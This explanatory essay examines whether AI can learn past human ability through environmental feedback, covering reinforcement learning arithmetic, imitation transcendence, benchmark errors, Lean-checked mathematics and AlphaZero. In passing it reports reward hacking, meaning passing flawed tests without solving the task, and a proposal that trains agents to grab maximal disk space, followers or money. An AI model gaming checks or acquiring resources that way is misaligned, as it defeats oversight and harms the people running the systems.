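# Can AI learn its way past human ability? The argument from environmental feedback and measurable goals

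## The claim that a machine can learn its way past human ability

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people wrote. Developers then refine them with more human material, such as worked examples from experts and ratings in which people pick the better of two answers. Some researchers think this approach stops yielding improvement somewhere near the level of the people who supplied the material. They think a system could get past that level by acting in an environment, with a goal that a program or an instrument can measure. The system tries things, developers train it on what worked, and the process repeats. Nobody has to supply the answers, or even know them, so the makers' knowledge need not limit what the system learns.

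Two papers from April 2025 make this claim. *Generalising from Self-Produced Data* (Alhajir, Dodgson and colleagues, 2025) argues that people cannot directly program or prompt artificial superintelligence into being, but that it can emerge when models interact with their environments and have measurable, objective goals. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by David Silver and Richard Sutton, predicts that a new generation of agents (AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions) will gain superhuman abilities mainly from experience, meaning data that an agent generates by acting and observing the result. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for helping to found reinforcement learning, the training technique on which the argument depends.

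"Superhuman" here means better than the best people at a stated task, and "superintelligence" means superhuman at nearly all cognitive tasks. Chess programs became superhuman decades ago but can do almost nothing else. Silver and Sutton expect capabilities beyond any human's in many domains, which is less than superintelligence by this definition, while Alhajir and colleagues claim a path to superintelligence itself. Much of the disagreement about the argument concerns the gap between those two outcomes.

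### One round of training, with numbers

The technique is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to achieve a goal by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour based on the results of its actions. The policy is the model viewed as a rule for choosing actions or outputs, which gives each option a probability in any situation. The environment is whatever the actions affect. The verifier is whatever determines whether an attempt succeeded, such as a proof checker, a suite of software tests, a simulator, a physical measurement or another model. The reward is the number the model is trained to increase, in the simplest case 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

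Suppose the task is to write a short program, and the verifier is a set of tests that the program has to pass. The model writes eight programs for the same problem. Two pass and six fail, so the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, and their mean is 2/8 = 0.25. Training then compares each attempt with that mean. The difference is the attempt's advantage:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

Each passing program gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each failing one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The training step changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the choices behind the two passing programs become more probable and those behind the other six less probable, in proportion to the advantage. Some methods first divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, here about 0.43, which gives +1.73 and −0.58 and preserves the signs and the three-to-one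 ratio.

How far one round moves the model depends on the step size, which the developer sets. In a toy case, the model has only two approaches to the problem. One always passes, and the model picks it with probability *p* = 0.25. The other always fails. Training adjusts the log-odds of picking the good approach, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Averaged over the eight attempts, the change is *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.1875 times the step size. With a step size of 1, the log-odds rise from −1.10 to −0.91, and the model then picks the good approach about 28.7% of the time. If later batches are large enough for their pass rates to match the model's odds, it reaches about 76% after ten rounds and passes 90% after eighteen. Progress is fastest when the model succeeds about half the time, then slows because once most attempts succeed, there is little left to tell them apart.

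A self-improvement loop repeats this kind of cycle without a person supplying the answers. When the model is a language model and a program can check its answers, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

The arithmetic already shows several of the difficulties. If all eight programs fail or all eight pass, every program's score equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. The loop therefore needs problems that the model solves some of the time. The advantage also depends only on the verifier's mark, so a program that passes by exploiting a flaw in the tests gets the same +0.75 as one that solves the problem. In the toy case, the model already used the good approach 25% of the time at the start, and eighteen rounds only made that approach habitual.

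### Two proposals for the loop

Alhajir and colleagues criticize language models first for depending on human data. Their second criticism draws on the logician Alfred Tarski, who argued that nobody can define truth for a language using only the resources of that language. They take this to mean that a language model that has only its training text can assign a low probability to "1 + 1 = 328" but cannot establish that it is false. To do that, it needs a standard outside the text, which they propose to get from the environment.

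Their worked example takes place in a network of containers, sealed-off compartments that run software. The goal is to occupy as much storage space as possible. A single language model drives three agents. The first explores the environment and records what storage exists and how the containers connect. The second uses that record to devise a strategy, and keeps a memory of earlier strategies to avoid repeating them. The third turns the strategy into Python code and tests it in an isolated container before running it for real. An automated checker then measures whether the program holds more space than before.

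Each run records the overall goal, the strategy and code, and the amount of disk space gained, which serves as the reward. The system uses the gained space to store the scripts that worked, and its developers retrain the model on those scripts. Space that holds folders, write-protected documents or other partitions is harder to take than empty space, so the paper argues that each advance forces the model to acquire a new skill. People steer the process by adding barriers to the environment, never by rewriting the program. The paper uses disk space as a demonstration and also suggests social media followers or the value of a trading account as goals.

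Alhajir and colleagues first did the retraining with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better of two answers more probable. They plan to switch to a method that compares many answers to the same prompt, much as in the round above.

None of this amounts to evidence yet. The paper offers a framework but reports no task scores from before and after retraining that would show a gain in capability. It does describe initial tests with Qwen 7B, a small model that anyone can download and retrain, which suited the purpose partly because it seldom refused to interfere with the system it was running on. But the paper leaves its two most important ideas to future work: that a model retrained on such results will generalise from them, and that data which passed a test against reality will resist model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy that occurs when developers train models repeatedly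 on model output.

Silver and Sutton propose a looser and more ambitious loop, with no single metric and no implemented system. Their paper, a preprint of a book chapter, describes how agents should change. Agents should learn from long streams of experience instead of short conversations, so that what they learn still affects what they do months later. They should act on the world through computers, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as through dialogue. They should also plan and reason from their own experience, partly with a world model (a learned predictor of what each action will lead to), and receive grounded rewards.

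A grounded reward is based on what happens in the environment after the model acts. Silver and Sutton contrast it with human prejudgement, where an expert rates a proposed action without waiting for the consequences. A grounded reward can still come from a person. If someone eats a cake and reports that it was tasty, the report is a grounded reward for the recipe, whereas a mark from a chef who has only read the recipe is prejudgement.

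In their example, a user asks a fitness assistant for help getting fitter. A reward function, which could itself be a neural network, translates the request into a combination of measurable signals, such as resting heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The agent makes recommendations over months, tracks how the signals change, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the reward. The user occasionally says whether the overall result is satisfactory, and that feedback corrects the reward function. Optimisation therefore happens at two levels, with a small amount of human judgement guiding a large amount of automatic learning. Alhajir and colleagues, by contrast, want a single number that needs no human assessment.

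Silver and Sutton do point to results, though from other systems. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for formal mathematics, which started with around a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also cite game programs such as AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. These are strong results, but in both cases the verifier was exact and took little compute to run. Silver and Sutton themselves say that the older game-playing agents never moved from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended ones. They predict that this move is now possible.

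### The other kind of self-improvement

"Self-improvement" also commonly refers to AI systems doing the research that designs their successors. Discovery Loop, a start-up that former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean co-founded, is an example. According to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*, the company says it has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which AI agents work on its models and infrastructure.

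In the loop that Alhajir and colleagues describe, a model attempts tasks and training changes its weights, while the learning method stays as people wrote it. Automated research produces a better method, a better design or faster infrastructure, and the system that found the improvement may learn nothing from it. Each process could help the other, since a model that practises programming may become more useful for AI research. But either could succeed while the other stalled, and automating half of a company's engineering would not show that a model can learn its way past human ability from its own attempts.

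### Who is betting on it

Silver and Sutton have each founded a company based on the idea since their paper appeared. Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence in London. Its goal, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, is what he calls an "endlessly learning superintelligence". He considers language models fundamentally limited because they rely on human knowledge. In an interview reported in Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, he compared human data to a fossil fuel that had provided a remarkable shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source with no limit.

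Investors have backed this heavily. Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round ever in Europe, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026). *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Kahn reports that six people joined in September with the title of cofounder, and that the company confirmed the hires but declined to say more. Four of the six had worked with Silver at DeepMind, and three of those four had helped him build AlphaStar, which could beat the best human players of the video game StarCraft II.

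Sutton founded his company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Nichols (2026) covered the launch in July 2026 in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. Both founders came from Keen Technologies, game developer John Carmack's start-up. Oak Lab will work on algorithms that learn in real time without storing or replaying data, according to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet*. Its long-term target is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

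Sutton now seems to think that the loop needs a different kind of learner before it will work. In 2025 he and Silver wrote that today's technology, with appropriately chosen algorithms, was already a powerful enough foundation. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reported that at the lab's launch Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said that they need fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking.

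He also disagrees with part of what others in this camp propose. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the two founders call synthetic data "a big mistake". They base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's picture of it is always an approximation, and the agent has to keep updating it. Alhajir and colleagues build their design around an archive of past successes for periodic retraining, which is close to the opposite of continual updating.

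### Seven premises

Neither paper sets out its case as a list. Put together, though, the route from a measurable goal to superintelligence needs the following.

1. Human data and judgement cap ability. Alhajir and colleagues hold that human-made training data limits a model to the best human expertise in a field, and that human benchmarks would probably mark genuinely new knowledge as error. Silver and Sutton add that an agent cannot discover a strategy that its human raters undervalue.

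2. Success can be checked above human level. The verifier has to recognise a good result that no person could have produced. That is easy for disk space and fairly easy for the tensile strength of a new material. It is much less clear for a legal strategy or an economic policy.

3. The reward stays tied to real success under heavy optimisation. A model under strong pressure to raise a number may find ways of raising it that do not achieve what the number was meant to measure, which is known as reward hacking. Alhajir and colleagues answer with a metric that the system can influence but not control. Silver and Sutton answer with user feedback that corrects the reward over time, and concede that this does not guarantee perfect alignment.

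4. Suitable new problems keep coming. Problems that the model always solves, or never solves, teach it nothing, as the round with eight programs showed. Silver and Sutton say that a stronger agent will quickly outgrow any fixed procedure for generating data, and they expect interaction with the world to supply harder material as the agent improves.

5. Training on the results adds ability. It is not enough for a model to become reliable at what it could already do one time in four. The rounds have to add up to things that the starting model could not do at all. There is a practical worry too, which Alhajir and colleagues call the warm start problem: after extensive training on broad data, a model may barely respond to retraining on a narrow set of new results, or may lose old skills in the process.

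6. The ability spreads beyond the measured tasks. Silver and Sutton invoke the hypothesis that a single reward, pursued very effectively in a complex environment, may be enough to produce broad intelligence, because the pursuit calls for so many different skills. Alhajir and colleagues expect a model to collect solutions to particular cases until it can theorise about how they relate. They doubt that transformers, the network design behind most language models, will do this well, and they put their hopes in diffusion models, which produce an output by refining it from noise.

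7. Returns do not fade before superintelligence. Silver and Sutton describe AlphaZero's improvement with more computing and more experience as potentially unlimited, but they also expect the slowness of physical experiments to act as a brake. Alhajir and colleagues stress that a trading balance has no upper bound. That is true of the balance, but it does not follow for the skill, since an account can grow for years on one good strategy.

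Premise 1 is the reason for moving beyond human data. If it is false, the loop might still work, but it would no longer be the only way to exceed human ability. Premises 2 to 5 describe what a system needs to become superhuman at one measurable task, provided that returns last until it overtakes the best people at that task. Superintelligence also requires premises 6 and 7, and even complete success at a single task gives much weaker support to either of them.

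## Whether human data and human tests set a ceiling

The premise that human data and human tests cap ability combines claims about imitation, rating and testing. A model that learns by copying people supposedly cannot outperform them. People who rate a model's answers cannot reward a good idea they don't recognise. And a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) with human-written answers will mark a correct new answer as wrong. The claim about imitation is the easiest to refute, because researchers have built models that outperform the people they copied.

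### How a copy can outdo its sources

Training on text adjusts a language model until the probability it gives each next word matches how often people wrote that word in that context. Suppose a thousand people answer a question with four options, and each person has a 40% chance of being right and a 20% chance of choosing each wrong option. A model that imitates them perfectly gives the right answer a 40% probability. If it picks answers at those odds, it scores 40%, the same as the people.

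Developers need not let it pick at those odds, though. A setting called temperature, written τ, raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At τ = 1 the right answer's share stays at 40%. It rises to 57% at τ = 0.5, 84% at 0.25, and 99.7% at 0.1. At low τ, the model's answer is in effect the majority vote of the people it learned from, which is almost always right even though none of them was right more than 40% of the time.

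Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a result in each direction. In their setting, *k* experts answer the same range of questions and contribute equally to the data. A perfect imitator's average reward *R* is then the average of the experts' rewards:

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

In this setting, a model that imitates experts and samples at temperature 1 provably cannot outperform the best of them, because its expected score is an average of theirs. At low temperature, it does outperform the best expert whenever its most probable answers score higher overall than that expert's answers.

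They tested this on chess, using data from Lichess, a free chess website whose records for January to October 2023 hold about a billion games. The researchers trained three small transformers on games by players rated below 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The training text gave each game as a string of move notation with its result, and the models learned to predict the next character. They were given no board, rules or player ratings, and no reward for good moves. Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, 100 at each of three strength settings whose Lichess ratings the researchers had measured. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

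At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. On the usual chess scales, a lead of 450 points means an expected score of about 93%, so the model limited to 1000 would have comfortably beaten the best players it had learned from. At temperature 1, neither model surpassed its sources.

Most of the gain came from a few positions. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the first model's average chance of winning by only about two percentage points, but in some positions the gain exceeded five. That fits the way weak players lose, which is by playing reasonable moves until they blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so a vote among them removes many of the blunders.

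The model limited to 1500 did not get past 1500. Voting removes only the errors that people do not share. If 40% of the thousand people know the right answer and 50% share one misconception, a low temperature makes the model wrong every time, which is worse than asking one of them at random. Zhang and colleagues think something similar happened here. In their view, a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not play like a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. They also found that moves in common positions varied least in the 1500 data. Because variety and player strength change together across the three data sets, the chess results cannot show which one mattered, although a toy classification model showed the same dependence on variety.

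A rating of 1500 is typical of an intermediate amateur and is below even the weakest Stockfish setting in the experiment. The researchers say that removing errors this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of a human expert.

A model can also surpass its sources by means other than voting. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a web of facts about fictional entities, then simulated experts who each knew part of it and held false beliefs about the rest. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on paragraphs these experts produced. With 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. A model can outperform even experts who share misconceptions if people write mostly about what they know. Most text about contract law, for example, comes from lawyers. A model can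 also combine facts from different experts. If one expert knows who employs an engineer and another knows where that employer has its headquarters, neither can name the city where the engineer's employer is based, but a model trained on both experts' writing may be able to.

In all these cases, somebody had already written down the correct pieces. These cases therefore leave only a narrower claim about imitation, that copying cannot supply a piece that nobody has. Silver and Sutton argue for roughly this version. They write that an agent trained on human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. They say people got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call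 a related hypothesis the abstraction barrier. They think a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, all of it from before Newton, would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity.

That seems right, but it is an intuition, because nobody has run the experiment. It is also unclear how much new knowledge needs new concepts and how much comes from combining old ones. Alhajir and colleagues concede that a model's skill at finding patterns could in theory yield insights people have missed, but they expect few in practice because they doubt transformers.

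### The shortage of text

A separate worry, which researchers call the data wall, is that developers will run out of human writing, whatever its quality. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later updated with figures for 2024) estimates the supply of text from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token, the word fragment that language models process, takes up about four bytes. These central values give about 440 trillion tokens. The paper's full simulation, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, gives 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

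The researchers estimate that, after removing duplicates, developers can train on only 10% to 40% of web text without losing much performance. But training on the same text several times can help as much as having three to five times more of it. With both adjustments, *Will we run out of data?*, the research institute Epoch AI's summary of the update, puts the effective stock at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

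The largest training sets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would grow 30-fold in just under four years, which agrees with the median forecast that the stock of human text will be used up in 2028. The forecasts range from 2026 to 2032. These are still the most careful estimates, but they assume that the trend will continue, and developers can depart from it. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later stages of training, which often include reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have started to use as much computing as training on general text, or more.

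The data wall gives developers a reason to look for other data, which helps explain the interest in learning from experience, but it does not show that ability stops at the human level. Models could be above or below the best people when text runs out, and a method that learned more from each sentence would raise the level they reach by then. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the shortage may well slow progress without blocking it. They point to other data from simulations, from interaction with environments, and from models that use extra computation to improve their answers and then train on them. Training on a model's own output carries a known danger, model collapse, which is part of the question of whether practice adds ability.

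### What a human rater cannot reward

The claim about rating is stronger. When people score a model's answers, training raises the probability of whatever they score highly. Suppose a model proposes eight strategies, and a rater gives seven conventional ones 6 out of 10 and gives 3 to an odd one that would work best. The mean is about 5.6, so the odd strategy gets an advantage of about −2.6, and training makes it rarer. Silver and Sutton call the result an "impenetrable ceiling". Adding raters helps if they disagree about whether the strategy is odd, but if the whole profession finds it odd, a larger panel will still score it low, and more consistently.

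By October 2026, OpenAI had published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced by an AI model. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. It is not known whether the proofs he had in mind are correct. But a mathematician who rates proofs by a first impression of the writing would mark down a correct proof in bad prose, and a model trained on such ratings would learn to write better prose.

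This ceiling is the limit of what people can judge, which is often well above what they can do. Most people can confirm a checkmate they would never have found. The ceiling also applies only when people judge an action before seeing its results. A patient can report less pain after a new treatment without understanding why it works. The claim is therefore a good argument against training on expert opinion alone, but it doesn't establish how far people, helped by instruments and programs, can check work they could not have produced.

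### Errors in the answer key

Taken literally, Alhajir and colleagues' worry about human benchmarks is about measurement, since a grading error does not make a model less capable. Errors in the answer key limit ability when developers train on the same answers, because training then pushes the model towards those errors too.

Answer keys contain many errors. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI's June 2026 update to FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The corrected version has 338 problems, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru.

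SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems graded by software tests. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A programmer who solved every problem correctly could therefore score about 84%, or higher if some of the solutions happened to pass the faulty tests.

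These audits confirm that errors in an answer key can cap a model's score. They give less support to the larger worry that tests suppress knowledge people do not have, because the errors were ordinary mistakes that people found once they looked. When a model's answer to a question repeatedly differs from the key, the benchmark's owners have a reason to recheck it, at least where somebody can work out which answer is right.

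### What Tarski's theorem does and does not limit

Alhajir and colleagues base their deeper argument that text is not enough on Tarski's idea of a metalanguage, a richer language for talking about another language's sentences from outside. They say that a language model has no metalanguage because it reasons entirely in the same layer as its data, and that it can therefore never establish that "1 + 1 = 328" is false.

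Tarski's theorem concerns formal languages that can express arithmetic. Every sentence in such a language can be given a code number, so statements about numbers can also serve as statements about sentences. Suppose the language had a formula, True(*n*), that held for the code numbers of exactly the true sentences. A standard construction then produces a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "True does not hold for the code number of *L*". But True holds for the code number of *L* exactly when *L* is true, so *L* would be true exactly when it is not true. This is a contradiction, so no such formula exists.

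This rules out a single formula that correctly sorts every sentence of the language as true or false, but we can still settle particular sentences. For example, we can refute "1 + 1 = 328" in a few steps using the ordinary rules of arithmetic, without leaving the language of arithmetic. For any fixed level of logical complexity, a formula in that language can even define truth for all its sentences up to that level.

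Besides, a language model is a system that computes probabilities, not a formal language, and it can use tools. If it runs Python code to check whether 1 + 1 equals 328, the code returns False, not a probability. The model might misread the output or the computer might have a fault, but a person with a calculator faces the same risks. People also reason in languages that don't meet Tarski's requirements, so if the argument worked, it would seem to show that people cannot know that 1 + 1 is not 328 either.

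Alhajir and colleagues could fairly reply that running Python is exactly the contact with an environment that they recommend. But the environment still does not supply a metalanguage, a language in which one can define truth for another language. A reading of free disk space shows whether a script gained space, but not whether most other sentences are true, including the one about 328. The reading also reaches the model as more text, in the same layer as everything else, so if the single layer were the obstacle, feedback would not remove it.

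Text alone does not always let a model distinguish a common error from a truth, and an outside check whose result does not depend on the model's own assessment can help. This part of the argument is sound and does not need Tarski. Formal proof is a very strong check of this kind, but Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Mathematicians who work from the same axioms face the same limit.

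### Measuring ability when no person has the answers

Showing that a system has passed the human level requires a way to measure performance above that level. The oldest way is competition. When two chess programs play each other, the rules determine who won, and a rating can summarise the results even if no spectator understands the moves. But a rating measures only a player's strength relative to its opponents. Where no rules determine the winner, as with two legal briefs, a judge has to choose, which brings back the problem with raters.

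Nobody has to judge the result of a physical test, such as whether an alloy bears a load or breaks. But these tests take time, and Genewein and colleagues note that faster computers do not, for example, speed up chemical reactions.

Consistency tests are easier to run. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed them for evaluating models that outperform people in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). If a model gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, at least one forecast must be wrong, and we can tell without knowing the outcome. They found that a chess engine much stronger than any person gave conflicting evaluations of equivalent positions. These tests can reveal errors but can't show that a model is accurate, since a forecaster that answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would pass this check without knowing anything about the events.

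Mathematics offers better tests, made of problems that nobody has solved but whose solutions a program can check. The program is usually Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark built this way. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the online catalogue of them, chose the 68 he found most interesting and difficult. To count as solved, a problem needs a complete Lean proof or disproof.

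The checker also has to withstand attempts to cheat. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the model works in a sealed container with no internet access, and a second container holds a clean copy of the checker. The checker accepts a submission only if it proves the exact statement posed, using only permitted axioms. People still have to trust the core of Lean, the checker and its sandbox, and the match between each formal statement and the original problem. Most statements came from an existing public library, and Bloom reviewed the ones Epoch had an AI system write.

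In the first run, in September 2026, each of five models got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. Epoch also made less systematic attempts with Astra on larger budgets, which brought its total to five, at a cost of over $220,000. Astra solved one of the five in all six attempts, for as little as $47. It solved another in one of three attempts, for $363. Most of the remaining problems were still unsolved after two to five attempts each.

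These scores probably understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model that found a proof but ran out of money while formalising it would score zero. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its proof ran to 18 pages, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove from scratch a deep result that the written proof could cite.

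By 29 October, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 as solved, a quarter of them in about two months. That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI and at any cost, so it is not comparable with the 3%. Many of the new solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

In September, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which presents an internal system's proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. The question is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that roughly 10,000 AI agents worked on it and that another model then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean. Quanta Magazine ran the headline *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million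 Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), but the Clay Institute had not accepted the proof in the days after the announcement.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. They came from an evaluation in which the company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

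The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. In late November, Infobae reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious, among the more than half that nobody has formalised. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which number in the thousands by the company's count. Without them, outsiders cannot calculate a meaningful success rate.

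Even for the part formalised in Lean, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about an earlier batch of OpenAI results. Somebody also has to confirm that the problem was open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, when the model had found existing papers that Bloom had not come across.

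No program can judge whether a result matters. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says the institute relied on mathematicians' opinions to grade the significance of each open problem in another of its benchmarks. So a human ceiling may persist here in a milder form. A loop that rewards any correct theorem does not favor important ones, and rewarding importance currently requires people to judge it.

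The Lean-checked results on long-open problems are strong evidence that starting from human text does not confine a model to what people already know. They are weaker evidence about what imitation alone can do. Current training generally combines human text with reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has not released the model, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

Every measure described here also applies to only one task at a time. According to Genewein and colleagues, no one yet knows how to design a finite, practical test of general intelligence above the human level, so a developer who claimed to have built a superintelligence would for now have no agreed way to prove it.

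## What self-taught game programs showed, and what they relied on

The clearest cases of programs that learned to surpass human ability without human examples come from board games. AlphaGo began by imitating human moves and then improved by playing itself. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without the human games, and AlphaZero soon extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver and Sutton cite AlphaZero as a system that discovered its own knowledge and note that its strategies changed how people play chess and Go.

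### How search teaches the network

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other, and a group of stones with no empty points next to it is captured. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single neural network that takes a position as input. It outputs a probability *p* for each possible move and an estimate *v* of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

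Before each move, the program explores 1,600 possible continuations, or simulations, in about 0.4 seconds. At every step of a simulation it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + k\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

Here *P*(*a*) is the network's probability for the move, *N*(*a*) is the number of simulations that have already tried it, *Q*(*a*) is the average estimate *v* of the positions those simulations reached, and *k* is a constant. The second term favours moves with a high *P*(*a*) that few simulations have tried. It shrinks as *N*(*a*) grows, so the choice depends more and more on *Q*(*a*). When the search ends, the program turns the number of simulations each move received into a search probability, π.

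Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The search discovers that A loses stones a few moves later, and its simulations end up split 400, 1,120 and 80. In the simplest case the search probabilities are those shares, 25%, 70% and 5%. The program picks its move by these odds, and when the game ends the rules give the result *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce this loss:

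$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

If the network estimated *v* = 0.2 and the player won, the first term is 0.8² = 0.64. The second term is 1.10, and would fall to its minimum of 0.75 if the network's move probabilities matched the search's. The third term penalises large weights. After enough such updates, the network favours B before any search. The next search starts from that better guess, and the cycle repeats.

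The network never sees a stronger player's move, yet its training targets are usually better than its own output, because the search carries judgements of later positions back to earlier ones. It is easier to see that a group has been captured than to foresee the capture five moves earlier. Near the end of a game, simulations reach finished positions, which the rules score exactly. Once the network has learned to judge those endings, it can learn the positions just before them, and so on back towards the opening. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) point out in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that averaging also helps, because errors in the network's evaluations tend to cancel out across a large tree of continuations.

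Search raised the final AlphaGo Zero network's Elo rating from 3,055 to 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. But averaging the network's evaluations cancels only errors that differ from one position to the next. If the network misjudges a whole family of positions in the same way, the search can reproduce that error in the training targets.

### What the programs achieved

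In its first run, AlphaGo Zero started from random play and trained for three days on 4.9 million games. It then won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

AlphaZero used nearly the same algorithm for three games but trained a separate network for each. It played against the champion programs Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi.

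| Game | Training games | Training time | Opponent | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero after three days | 60 wins, 40 losses |

The training times are short because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated the games in parallel. A person playing ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. Only the method was general, however, since the network that learned chess could not play Go.

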